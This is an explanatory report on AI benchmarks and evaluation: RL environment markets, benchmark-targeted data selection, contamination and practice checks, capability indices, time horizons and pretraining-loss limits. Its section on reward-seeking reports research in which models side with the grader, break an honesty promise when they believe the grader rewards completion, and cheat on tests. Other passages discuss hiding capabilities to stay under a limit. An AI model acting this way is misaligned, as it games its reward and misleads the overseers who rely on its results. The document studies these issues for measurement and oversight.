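Some customers also fine-tune their models on successful attempts. This needs only one good attempt at a task, whereas RL needs several attempts of different quality and a reliable grader. One founder said that developers behind the leaders tend to prefer fine-tuning because large-scale RL is hard to set up. Sellers don't always know which method their customers use.

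Mathematics and coding came first because their answers are easy to check. One interviewee thought demand for mathematics tasks might now be shrinking, and a founder said these tasks don't transfer as well to other skills. Coding remained a major source of demand, and demand for office tasks, such as filing an expense report or updating customer records, was growing quickly. One founder thought office work suited developers perfectly because it is valuable and easy to quantify.

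Barber and Denain report these typical prices:

| Item | Price |
|---|---|
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| High-quality copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One task | $200–$2,000, and rarely $20,000 |
| Contract for one quarter | often six or seven figures |
| Exclusive rights | 4–5 times the non-exclusive price |

They also cite an estimate from Mechanize, an environment company, that developers spend about $2,400 on computation for each task during RL. At that rate, training on a bad task wastes more money than buying it. Total spending on environments was large but much smaller than spending on computation. Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year, while OpenAI was projected to spend about $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026.

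The interviewees said that robustness against reward hacking was the most important mark of quality. Making a grader robust takes many rounds of testing and repair. The biggest obstacle to growth was keeping quality up while making more tasks. Companies could find experts fairly easily but struggled to manage them, check their work and make sure they weren't just using a language model to write it. One researcher complained that many of the simulated websites on sale were buggy and useless.

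Foody's talk, from around mid-2026, describes a bigger market. Mercor's tasks cost between $50 and $10,000 each, and he says some leading developers might buy 50,000 a month. At $2,000 each, a price he gives for legal tasks, that would be $100 million a month. Experts worked 2.5 million hours for Mercor in one quarter. To check a grader, the company runs a model ten times on a task, scores the attempts and has AI systems and people review the scores. Foody says models can help write tasks but can't reliably identify their own mistakes, so people still have to write most of the grading criteria if a developer wants to improve its best model.

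Foody also reports that Mercor trained GLM 4.7, an open-weight Chinese model, on only 1,800 tasks from its APEX Agents collection, using about $500,000 of computation. The model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. At $2,000 each, the tasks would have cost $3.6 million, about seven times as much as the computation. Foody was promoting his company's product, and he didn't say whether the legal tasks used for scoring were separate from those used for training. He did report gains on other benchmarks that lacked the simulated company files used in training, which would be better evidence of a general improvement.

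Handshake, which began as a job site for graduates, is growing too. Its gross annualized revenue from AI training has risen from $550 million to nearly $1 billion, according to Hornstein and Weinberg's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI*. That figure includes more than environments, since such companies also hire professionals to grade models' answers. Futurum Group's *Mercor Bets on Real-World AI Training* reports that Mercor is acquiring Deeptune, a specialist in RL environments.

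Foody expects the next tasks to be much longer, taking a person 100 or even 1,000 hours, and to involve simulated colleagues. Most people he asks say that 60% or 70% of their tasks at work require interacting with others, but he guesses that only about 1% of evaluations measure how well models do this.

### Choosing pretraining data that resembles a benchmark

An evaluation can also influence a model much earlier, when the developer chooses the pretraining text. Developers usually start with an enormous collection of web pages and filter out most of it. They often choose a filter by training models on the filtered text and comparing their benchmark scores, so benchmarks already influence the choice of data indirectly. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), a paper from Apple, examines what happens when researchers use benchmarks to select the data directly.

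Its method, benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR), has three steps:

1. A small language model converts over 14,000 benchmark questions and a sample of 10 million web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar content get similar lists.
2. Each question ranks the documents by their similarity to it. A document's score is the best rank that any question gives it, so it needs to be very close to only one question.
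3. The researchers train a simple, fast classifier to recognise the top 10% of the sample. They run it on the whole collection and keep the highest-scoring tenth of the text.

The researchers trained over 500 models to compare BETR with other filters. On ten standard benchmarks of knowledge, common sense and language understanding, models trained on text chosen by BETR needed 35–55% of the computation to match models trained with the best existing filters, and about a fifth to match models trained on unfiltered text.

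These gains probably didn't come from leaked answers. BETR used the benchmarks' training questions, and using the test questions instead made almost no difference, with average scores of 62.3 and 62.4. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the questions.

The choice of benchmark strongly affected what the models could do. When the researchers selected text to match PIQA, a test of physical common sense, the model scored 82.6 on PIQA but only 27.0 on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions on which guessing would score 25. When they selected text to match MMLU, a model of the same size scored 53.0 on MMLU and 74.1 on PIQA.

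The researchers also compared targeting the ten evaluation benchmarks with targeting 39 others. The table shows average scores for larger training runs, in which models with 7 billion parameters were trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or pieces of text.

| How the text was chosen | Ten standard benchmarks | 39 other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline, an existing filter | 64.8 | 46.3 |
| BETR, targeting the 39 others | 65.0 | 46.4 |
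| BETR, targeting the ten standard ones | 66.5 | 44.2 |

Targeting the ten standard benchmarks gave the best score on those ten but lowered scores on the others by about 2 points. A developer who looked only at the standard benchmarks would have missed this loss. Targeting the 39 others was hardly better than the existing filter on either set, although it did somewhat better on a second collection of web pages. The existing filter was already indirectly targeted at benchmarks, since its designers had used them to test many candidate examples of "good" text.

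Targeting more benchmarks made the models more general. Increasing the number of targets from one to five didn't improve scores on the ten standard benchmarks, but scores rose steadily as the number grew towards 39. Larger models needed less filtering. The best share of text to keep was about 3% for a fairly small training run and about 30% for one with a thousand times as much computation. The choice of benchmark may therefore affect the largest models less.

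Unlike RL, this method needs only example questions, so a team with a specialist suite could use it before it had a working environment or grader. The method might also help with later RL, since Zhang and colleagues found that RL could extend a skill to a new setting only if the model had seen that setting in pretraining.

### Models that learn to please the grader

After RL, a model may do a task properly for the wrong reason, namely that it expects the grader to reward good work. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, call this reward-seeking. Reward-seeking is hard to detect because a reward-seeker and a model that does what its developers want behave identically whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

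An obvious way to test whether a model follows its grader or its users is to tell it that the two want different things. But models sometimes recognise this as a test and choose the answer they think will look good. Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI instead changed what the model believed by fine-tuning it on thousands of invented memos, articles and papers.

In one set of documents, the grader prefers list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in the programming language Python, and users prefer ordinary loops. In the other set, the preferences are reversed. The researchers train one copy of the model on each set, give both copies the same coding tasks and calculate

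gap = rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them − rate when users prefer them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents need to describe both preferences because, in early trials that gave only one, models treated it as everyone else's preference too. For most results, the researchers convert the rates to log-odds, log(rate / (1 − rate)), before subtracting, because a rate already close to 0% or 100% can't move much further.

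They checked the method on models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, it correctly identified which party each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to copies of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in an RL run aimed at capabilities, with no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. Its choices between the other parties, such as users and leadership, changed comparatively little.

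In another test, with higher stakes than the one on programming style, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A copy from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. For an earlier copy, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late copy was able to keep its promise, but whether it did depended heavily on which behavior it believed the grader rewarded.

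Reward hacking seems to strengthen this tendency. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, that had learned to cheat on tests. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version.

These results come mostly from coding tasks, and the trend in o3 was stronger on some evaluations than on others. The trend may not appear in every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, December 2026) tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published copies from before and after RL, and did not find the effect. Olmo's RL training may have been too limited to produce it.

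There is a theoretical reason to expect reward-seeking to become more common as developers train on more environments. Suppose a developer has enough computation for 10,000 training steps, split evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment gets 1,000 steps of practice if there are 10 environments, but only 10 steps if there are 1,000. A habit of working out what the grader will check is useful in every environment, so it can get practice in all 10,000 steps however many environments there are.

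*Physics of RL* models this idea mathematically. In the model, reward-seeking becomes more likely as environments become more varied, provided that it helps the AI score well on average and carries over between environments at least as well as more specific skills do. The post calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, including the assumption that getting better at a task by ordinary means doesn't help a reward-seeker do it.

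Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework for measuring which training pressures make some traits more common during RL. Most arguments about such changes have been qualitative so far, and the framework is meant to give researchers a way to test them.

Varied environments should strengthen useful general skills as well as reward-seeking, since skills like arithmetic and checking one's work help in many environments. The argument therefore doesn't show that developers should train on fewer environments. But it does weaken the usual remedy for a model that has learned the wrong lesson, which is to add training tasks on which that lesson leads to a low score. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not work on a reward-seeker, because a model that correctly guesses what each new grader rewards will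 score well on the new tasks too.

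## What a rising score shows about progress

If a new model scores 55% on the interpretability suite and its predecessor scored 40%, the new model may be more capable. But it may also have had a better harness, practiced more on similar tasks, or seen the answers during training. A researcher who wants help with real work needs to know which of these explains the 15-point gain, because leaked answers don't help a model outside the test.

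### Four causes and how to separate them

Elicitation is the easiest cause to check, because the team can swap harnesses. If the old model scores 48% with the new harness, then 8 of the 15 points came from the harness and 7 from the model. It's best to run both models with both harnesses, since a harness can help one model and hurt another, as Claude Code did on CORE-Bench.

Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025) made separate forecasts for agents with little elicitation and for heavily optimised ones. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, it predicted that the former would score 54% at the start of 2026 and the latter 87%. A chart that mixed the two kinds of agent could show a 33-point jump without any change in the underlying models.

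To check for leaked answers, the team can write new tasks of the same kind, after the models' training data ends, and compare the gains:

gain from leaks ≈ gain on the old tasks − gain on the new tasks

Suppose the old model scores 40% on the old tasks and 39% on the new ones, while the new model scores 55% and 45%. The gains are 15 and 6 points, so leaks may account for about 9 points of the gain on the old tasks. The old model's similar scores suggest the two sets are equally hard. But with 100 tasks in each set, the standard error of that 9-point difference is about 7 points, even if the two models' results have a correlation of 0.5, so a suite this small can detect only severe leaks.

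Using new tasks does not remove the effect of practice, because a model trained on thousands of similar circuits will also do well on new ones. Evaluators can check for this effect by giving both models the same practice and testing them again. If the gap between their scores closes, unequal practice probably caused it.

There is no separate check for greater ability, which is whatever part of the score increase the other three explanations don't account for. The best evidence for it is a gain on tasks that need the same skill but look different. For the interpretability suite, that evidence could come from tests on circuits from ordinary language models, or from a trial of whether researchers finish their projects sooner with the model's help.

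### Giving every model the same practice

Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, applied the practice check to more than 50 open base models with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They use "training on the test task" to mean using knowledge of a benchmark to decide what to train on, for instance by adding multiple-choice questions to the pretraining text. They don't consider this cheating, but it makes comparisons unfair if some developers do it more than others.

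They divided the models into those trained before and after November 2023 and fitted a line of this form:

score = a × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the pretraining compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise, r is the score from guessing, and N is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones. The main quantity is θ, the newer models' advantage at the same compute. It was several points on MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions, and well over 10 points on the word problems in GSM8K.

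The researchers then fine-tuned every model on the same practice data, a large set of multiple-choice questions for MMLU and worked mathematics problems for GSM8K. The older models improved much more than the newer ones, and θ fell to around zero on both tests.

A second experiment suggested that the question format was part of the explanation. On two other benchmarks, ARC and HellaSwag, the newer models had no clear advantage when the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to each full answer. An advantage appeared when they rewrote the same questions with lettered options, like MMLU's, but it disappeared once the older and newer models had equal practice.

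The correction also changed the evidence for emergence, the apparently sudden arrival of an ability in models above a certain size. Small models score no better than chance on MMLU, and scores then rise sharply as compute grows. After practice, much smaller models beat chance, and the improvement with scale looked more gradual.

This removes only the apparent progress in how efficiently developers turned compute into scores. The progress that came from more compute remains, since θ compares models at equal compute. The conclusion about efficiency needs care, because hundreds of thousands of practice problems can teach mathematics as well as a format, so the older models may have caught up by learning something the newer ones already knew. These were also base models from 2024 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence about the reasoning models that followed.

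Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt later extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (2025). Without shared practice, benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were meant to test similar skills. With it, the rankings agreed much better, and a single underlying factor accounted for nearly all the variation in scores. This matters for specialist suites because some of what looks like one model's advantage in law or chemistry may come from practice that a rival could easily be given.

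A company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own documents should look at the score after fine-tuning, while someone who will use the model as released should look at the score before it. A specialist team with access to the weights could report both.

### Choosing the best score and training for the test

Developers can also raise a score by choosing what to publish. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site let some developers test many versions privately and publish only the one they preferred. Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4.

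Picking the version with the highest rating inflates the score even if all the versions are equally good, just as picking the best of 20 prompts does. With a standard error of 10 rating points, the highest of 27 ratings would be about 20 points too high on average. Testing the chosen version again and publishing only the second result corrects this.

Developers with many models on the Arena also collected more of its conversations, which they could use for training. In Singh and colleagues' experiment, raising the share of Arena data in a fine-tuning mixture from 0% to 70% increased a model's win rate on a related test from 23.5% to 49.9% but did not improve its MMLU score. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, including how much private testing helps. The training result is less open to that objection, and is a clear case of practice that helped on one kind of test but not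 on another.

Kutasov and colleagues found something similar in a very different field. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), they tried several ways to stop older Claude models misbehaving in fictional dilemmas. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. Training the model to advise people on ethical dilemmas, which is less like the test, cut misbehaviour on the test to about zero. Documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, and stories about AIs behaving well, also helped. A developer who looked only at the test might have thought the direct training worked well. Held-out tasks from the same source would probably have shown the gain too, so an audit in a different format is worth running even when a held-out set already exists.

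### What a given amount of compute can reach

Another way to judge a new score is to ask whether it is unusual for a model of that size. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones to estimate the scores developers can reach after post-training, given the compute used to train the base model.

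They estimated the 98th percentile of scores at each level of compute, because the very highest scores are often outliers. The fitted curve has the form

attainable score = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + b log₁₀ C)))

where y₀ is the lowest level, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. These are the estimates for a base model trained with 10²⁴ operations, which is modest by the standards of the leading developers:

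| Benchmark | What it mainly tests | Attainable score |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following precise instructions | 83% |
| BBH | A mixture of difficult reasoning tasks | 70% |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic knowledge | 56% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard competition mathematics | 54% |
| MUSR | Reasoning about long stories | 54% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 42% |

The researchers fitted the curves to one period's models and tested them on the next period's to see whether the curves were moving. By design, about 2% of models should lie above the curve. A higher share among the newer models, such as 6%, would mean that developers were getting more out of the same compute. On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, the share stayed within 2 percentage points of the expected 2%. Newer models kept exceeding the old curve on mathematics and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval.

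Knowledge and reasoning tests also differed in how much post-training raised scores. Base models were already close to the attainable score on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. This makes sense if a model must learn most of its facts in pretraining, while post-training can greatly improve how it works through a problem or follows an instruction.

The distance between a base model's score and the curve is a rough guide to the elicitation gap, but it also includes anything the model learned in post-training. The data can't show why the mathematics curve rose, since better post-training methods and more practice on competition problems would both raise it. Leaked test problems seem a less likely explanation, at least for leading models, because the researchers found no clear evidence that contamination had inflated scores on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition.

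If a specialist team's suite mostly tests facts, a big gain without more pretraining is unusual, and the team should check for leaked answers or new training data from that field. If the suite mostly tests reasoning, better post-training is an ordinary explanation for the gain. The curves describe open-weight models that people chose to submit or test, so a new training method could still produce better results than the curves show.

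### Combining many tests into one index

Any single benchmark eventually stops being informative. GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU in 2020 and GPT-4.1 scored 90.2% in 2025, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can't score much above 93% by answering correctly. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks so that newer ones can still measure progress after older ones stop being informative.

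It uses item response theory, a method from human exams. Each model gets one capability number and each benchmark gets two numbers, for its difficulty and for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. Then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is its sharpness. On a benchmark with D = 140 and α = 0.1, a model with a capability of 150 should score 73% and one with a capability of 130 should score 27%. In practice Epoch AI knows only the scores, and a computer searches for the values of C, D and α that fit them best. Models don't all need to take the same tests, as long as there is enough overlap to connect them.

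By this measure, progress has accelerated. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the change to April 2024, after which the best score rose almost twice as fast as before. The change roughly coincides with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

The size of a step on the index depends on the formula, though, which assumes that scores on every benchmark follow an S-shaped curve that varies only in position and steepness. A different shape would probably leave the order of the models much the same but change the distances between them. Test designers also target tasks that current models do poorly on, so the choice of available benchmarks depends partly on the models.

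For a specialist, the larger problem is that each model has only one capability score, C, which dilutes a strength in one field just as a general benchmark's total does. If only one of 40 equally weighted benchmarks covers chemistry, a model whose chemistry result implies a capability of 170 and whose other results imply 150 will have a C of about 150.5. A model with a similar advantage in law and no special ability in chemistry could have the same C.

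The formula partly solves this problem. If a model's index predicts a score of 73% on a chemistry suite and the model scores 90%, the extra 17 points are evidence of something specific to chemistry. That could still be practice on similar questions, so the team would need to run the checks for practice and leaks before attributing the extra points to chemistry ability.

Even one domain may be too broad for a single score. In April 2026, Anthropic restricted access to its new Claude Mythos Preview because of what it described as a leap in hacking ability. Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), assessing the model's ability to find software flaws separately from its ability to exploit them by turning them into working attacks. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos had made a real jump in exploitation, about seven months ahead of the trend,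 but that its practical gain in finding flaws was unclear.

Exploiting flaws is probably easier to measure than finding them, because an attack either works or it doesn't. A count of flaws found means little unless we know what an older model or an ordinary scanning tool would have found in the same code for the same money. An average of the two scores would not have shown performance on either skill.

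### Measuring progress by the length of tasks

METR's time horizon puts models on a scale that is easier to picture. A model's 50% horizon is the time that skilled people take on tasks the model completes half the time. METR records how long people need for each task, then fits an S-shaped curve to the model's successes and failures. If t is the human time and h is the horizon, the curve can be written as

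chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

A model with a 2-hour horizon and b = 1 would succeed at 80% of half-hour tasks, 67% of one-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks. A 2-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean the model can reliably complete two-hour tasks.

The estimate depends on the choice of tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and corrected some of the old ones. GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and an early GPT-4's fell by 57%, although the models had not changed. The estimated doubling time since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days, which raises the horizon's yearly growth from almost fivefold to almost sevenfold.

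The human times are also uncertain. Of the 31 tasks that METR expected to take people 8 hours or more, only 5 had measured times and the rest had estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data with these uncertainties included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if the human times were all wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from each other, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3, up or down. The trend is therefore more reliable than any one model's horizon.

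Equal multiples of task length aren't equal steps in difficulty either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used a more flexible curve and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

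By January 2026, METR had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't do. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers abilities that could speed up AI research and that METR also finds increasingly hard to measure. The update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article.

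Longer tasks are expensive to calibrate. If three experts each spend 100 hours on one task, METR pays for 300 hours of skilled work to get one point on the horizontal axis. The open-ended tasks have a different problem, which is that no program can mark them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

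These results suggest that time horizons based on checkable tasks may exaggerate progress in research as a whole. RL works best on tasks whose answers a program can verify, and those tasks are also the easiest to put in a benchmark. Choosing a good research question is a large part of a scientist's job, but it may take months to find out whether the choice was good.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure the gap between benchmark performance and everyday work using data that OpenAI and Google published about their own work. At an 80% success rate, the horizons he inferred from benchmark scores were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The exact ratios deserve little weight, because converting ECI scores into horizons can introduce error and a company's everyday work has looser standards of success than a benchmark. But a factor of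 30 is hard to explain by conversion errors alone.

### Pretraining loss as a speed limit

Developers have started to look for a measure that doesn't need tasks. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed pretraining loss. Loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale, and its natural logarithm is the loss. A loss of 0.90 means the model gives the right next token a probability of about 41%, as a geometric average, and a loss of 0.70 means about 50%.

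Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that the many techniques developers apply after pretraining mostly harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict. If so, loss gives advance notice of new abilities, including ones nobody has written a test for. He suggests that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*).

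OpenAI also published the losses of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate that loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. The sample is small. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a concern that the way loss was measured could have produced the sudden acceleration, though he doubts it.

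Mowshowitz also points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, had similar losses. OpenAI's models became far more useful in those years, so nearly all of that progress must have come from post-training and the move to reasoning models. OpenAI's losses therefore don't show the acceleration that Epoch AI's index puts in April 2024, only a later one in February 2026.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, made this his main objection in December. As Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, explains, loss does not depend on RL, because developers measure it on the raw pretrained model. He compared OpenAI's losses with Anthropic's internal version of the ECI. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports the figures:

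| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's internal index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three versions of Claude Sonnet show the same pattern. They had nearly identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140. According to the unofficial notes *Epoch AI*, the internal index relies mostly on Anthropic's own benchmarks, and its scores aren't directly comparable with the public ones. The order of the models is more informative than the exact gaps.

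Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on capability but no upper bound. Pachocki could reply that o3's ability was latent in a base model like GPT-4o's, and that loss measured the potential correctly. This is the earlier disagreement about whether RL elicits abilities or adds them. The answer matters less for a speed limit than for theory, because a limit on loss would not have controlled when those 22 points arrived, even if all of them were latent.

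Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its loss look worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example: a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable, yet it would have infinite perplexity on any text containing one. Auditors would notice that, but subtler changes to the training data or the objective might be hard to distinguish from honest research. Larsen and colleagues suggest that auditors could briefly train the model to bring out abilities the developer had hidden, much as researchers unlock password-locked models.

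A model can have a lower loss and still be less accurate, even without any gaming. Suppose two models answer ten yes-or-no questions. One gives the right answer a probability of 60% every time, so it gets all ten right with an average loss of 0.51. The other gives the right answer 95% on nine questions and 5% on the tenth, so it gets one wrong, but its average loss is only 0.35. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) proves more generally that choosing the model with lower perplexity doesn't always select the more accurate one.

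Loss per token is not directly comparable between companies, because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI, which lowers its loss per token. If one model divides a passage into 1,300 tokens with a loss of 0.90 each, and another divides it into 1,700 tokens with a loss of 0.70 each, their total losses are 1,170 and 1,190. The second model is slightly worse at predicting the passage, despite its much lower loss per token. *The Weighted Perplexity Benchmark* corrects for this by dividing both totals by the same number of tokens. Using the first model's 1,300, the second model's loss is 1,190 / 1,300, or about 0.92, compared with 0.90 for the first. The correction also requires both companies to use the same text, and at present each uses its own. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create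 a shared dataset.

Kaplan's third objection bears most directly on what developers would do. If a limit covers only pretraining, companies have a reason to put more effort into RL, perhaps on smaller base models, and Kaplan thinks RL carries a greater risk of misalignment. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on his post, adds that Anthropic has thousands of RL environments and some evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026) notes that companies would also have time to find better training methods. Larsen and colleagues warn that such methods could pile up unused, then leak to a rival or produce a sudden jump once the limit ended.

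Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss. They think post-training alone could plausibly turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, so a lasting slowdown would have to cover more than loss, but they see this as a reason to add further limits later. Pachocki also listed advances outside pretraining among the weaknesses of his proposal. The disagreement with Kaplan is narrower than it first appears, since Kaplan also supports publishing losses.

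Kaplan would add a capability score taken after post-training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and an estimate of how much AI is speeding up AI research. He also wants independent auditors inside the companies. The capability score would reflect gains from RL that loss doesn't measure, but unlike loss, it would depend on how well the model's capabilities were elicited. A developer close to a limit could report a lower score by using a poor harness or too little thinking time, so the auditors would have to try to get the best performance out of the model themselves.

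## How benchmarks direct developers' effort

Most public benchmarks give developers a reason to report high scores, although a developer close to an agreed limit would have a reason to report a low one. Even a test that nobody trains on can affect what later models do well, by changing what researchers study, what companies advertise and what managers fund.

### Who acts on a benchmark score

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States about how they use benchmarks at work. Eight worked in research, eight on products and three in policy.

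Benchmarks influenced the researchers the most. One said that a paper won't get published if it doesn't beat the benchmark, and another said that the goal in academia is "to just push the number higher". A third said that a public dataset attracts technical people to a problem. People in product and policy jobs also used benchmarks to compare models, but they often wanted other evidence before making a big decision, and some wrote their own tests.

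Bad scores had more effect than good ones. A research engineer called a very poor result a "hammer blow" that could end a project, and a scientist working on products described working late nights to replace a model version whose scores had dropped. But a software developer said they had never seen anyone launch a product, or decide not to, because of a benchmark.

Benchmarks can direct developers' effort even if they are used only to stop bad releases. Suppose a new version of a model is slightly worse at fixing code and slightly worse at comforting patients. If the company tests only coding, its staff will fix the coding problem and release the model still worse at comforting patients. Nineteen interviews can show that such pressures exist, but not how common they are.

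Koyejo, one of the study's co-authors, explains in *Compass and certificate* why researchers trust benchmarks more than buyers do. A researcher needs a compass, which only has to point the right way, while a buyer or regulator needs a certificate that a system is good enough. When another team built a new test set for ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, the models' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points but their order hardly changed. A researcher could therefore have trusted the old test to choose between two methods, but a customer could not have relied on the advertised accuracy.

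*Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025), a review of about 110 studies from 2014 to 2024 for the European Commission's research centre, concludes that benchmarks repeatedly become targets for optimisation. Companies use high scores to attract customers and investors. By one estimate, OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computation to score well on the original ARC-AGI puzzles. Regulators are starting to rely on benchmarks too. Under the EU's AI Act, benchmark results will help determine which general-purpose models pose systemic risks, so a high score on some tests could bring extra obligations.

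The review also describes how a poor choice of benchmark can last. A test may become standard because it appeared alongside a popular model, and researchers then have to report results on it to get published. In medicine, one of the reviewed studies found no benchmarks for the tasks that clinicians most urgently wanted help with. But publishing a benchmark doesn't guarantee attention. Another study of 3,765 benchmarks found that only a small minority came into wide use. Eriksson and colleagues included only papers that were mainly about the problems with benchmarks, so they can't weigh those problems against the benefits.

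### SWE-bench and the first coding agents

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) has had an unusually large influence. It contains 2,294 tasks from 12 popular Python projects on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. In each task, the model gets the project's code, which averages 438,000 lines, and an issue, usually a bug report or feature request. It has to write a change that resolves the issue. The grader then runs the project's own tests. At least one of these failed before the human fix and passed after it, and others check that the model's change hasn't broken anything else.

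The best model, Claude 2, solved 1.96% of the tasks, or about 45. Even when the researchers gave it the files that needed changing, it solved 4.8%.

Jimenez and colleagues meant to influence development as well as measure it. They wrote that the field needed benchmarks that would help shape future models, and they released 19,000 training tasks from 37 other projects. They fine-tuned two open models on part of this data. The models had mostly produced placeholders or unrelated code before the training, and afterwards they solved 0.7% of the test tasks.

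Other researchers soon built systems for the same task. In May 2024, *Can Github issues be solved with Tree Of Thoughts?* (2024) listed SWE-agent, a harness with its own interface for working on code, and MAGIS, which gives several agents different roles. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 easier tasks, GPT-4 scored 2.7% with an early harness and 28.3% with a later one called CodeR, according to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The gain came from people's work on harnesses, which they measured with SWE-bench.

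By the end of 2024, "issue resolving" was a research topic with its own training methods. *Repository Structure-Aware Training Makes SLMs Better Issue Resolver* (2024) developed one for small language models and ran all its issue-resolving experiments on a SWE-bench dataset. Papers like this one are good evidence that the benchmark changed what academics worked on, but weaker evidence that it influenced the large AI companies, which had commercial reasons to build coding agents anyway.

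### Verified becomes the standard

OpenAI wanted to use SWE-bench to track whether its models could act autonomously, as part of its policy on severe risks. But some of the tasks were nearly impossible. In one, the model had to produce a warning with exactly the right wording, although the issue never mentioned a warning. OpenAI had 93 programmers review 1,699 tasks, with three checking each one. They rejected 68.3%, and 500 of the rest became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024.

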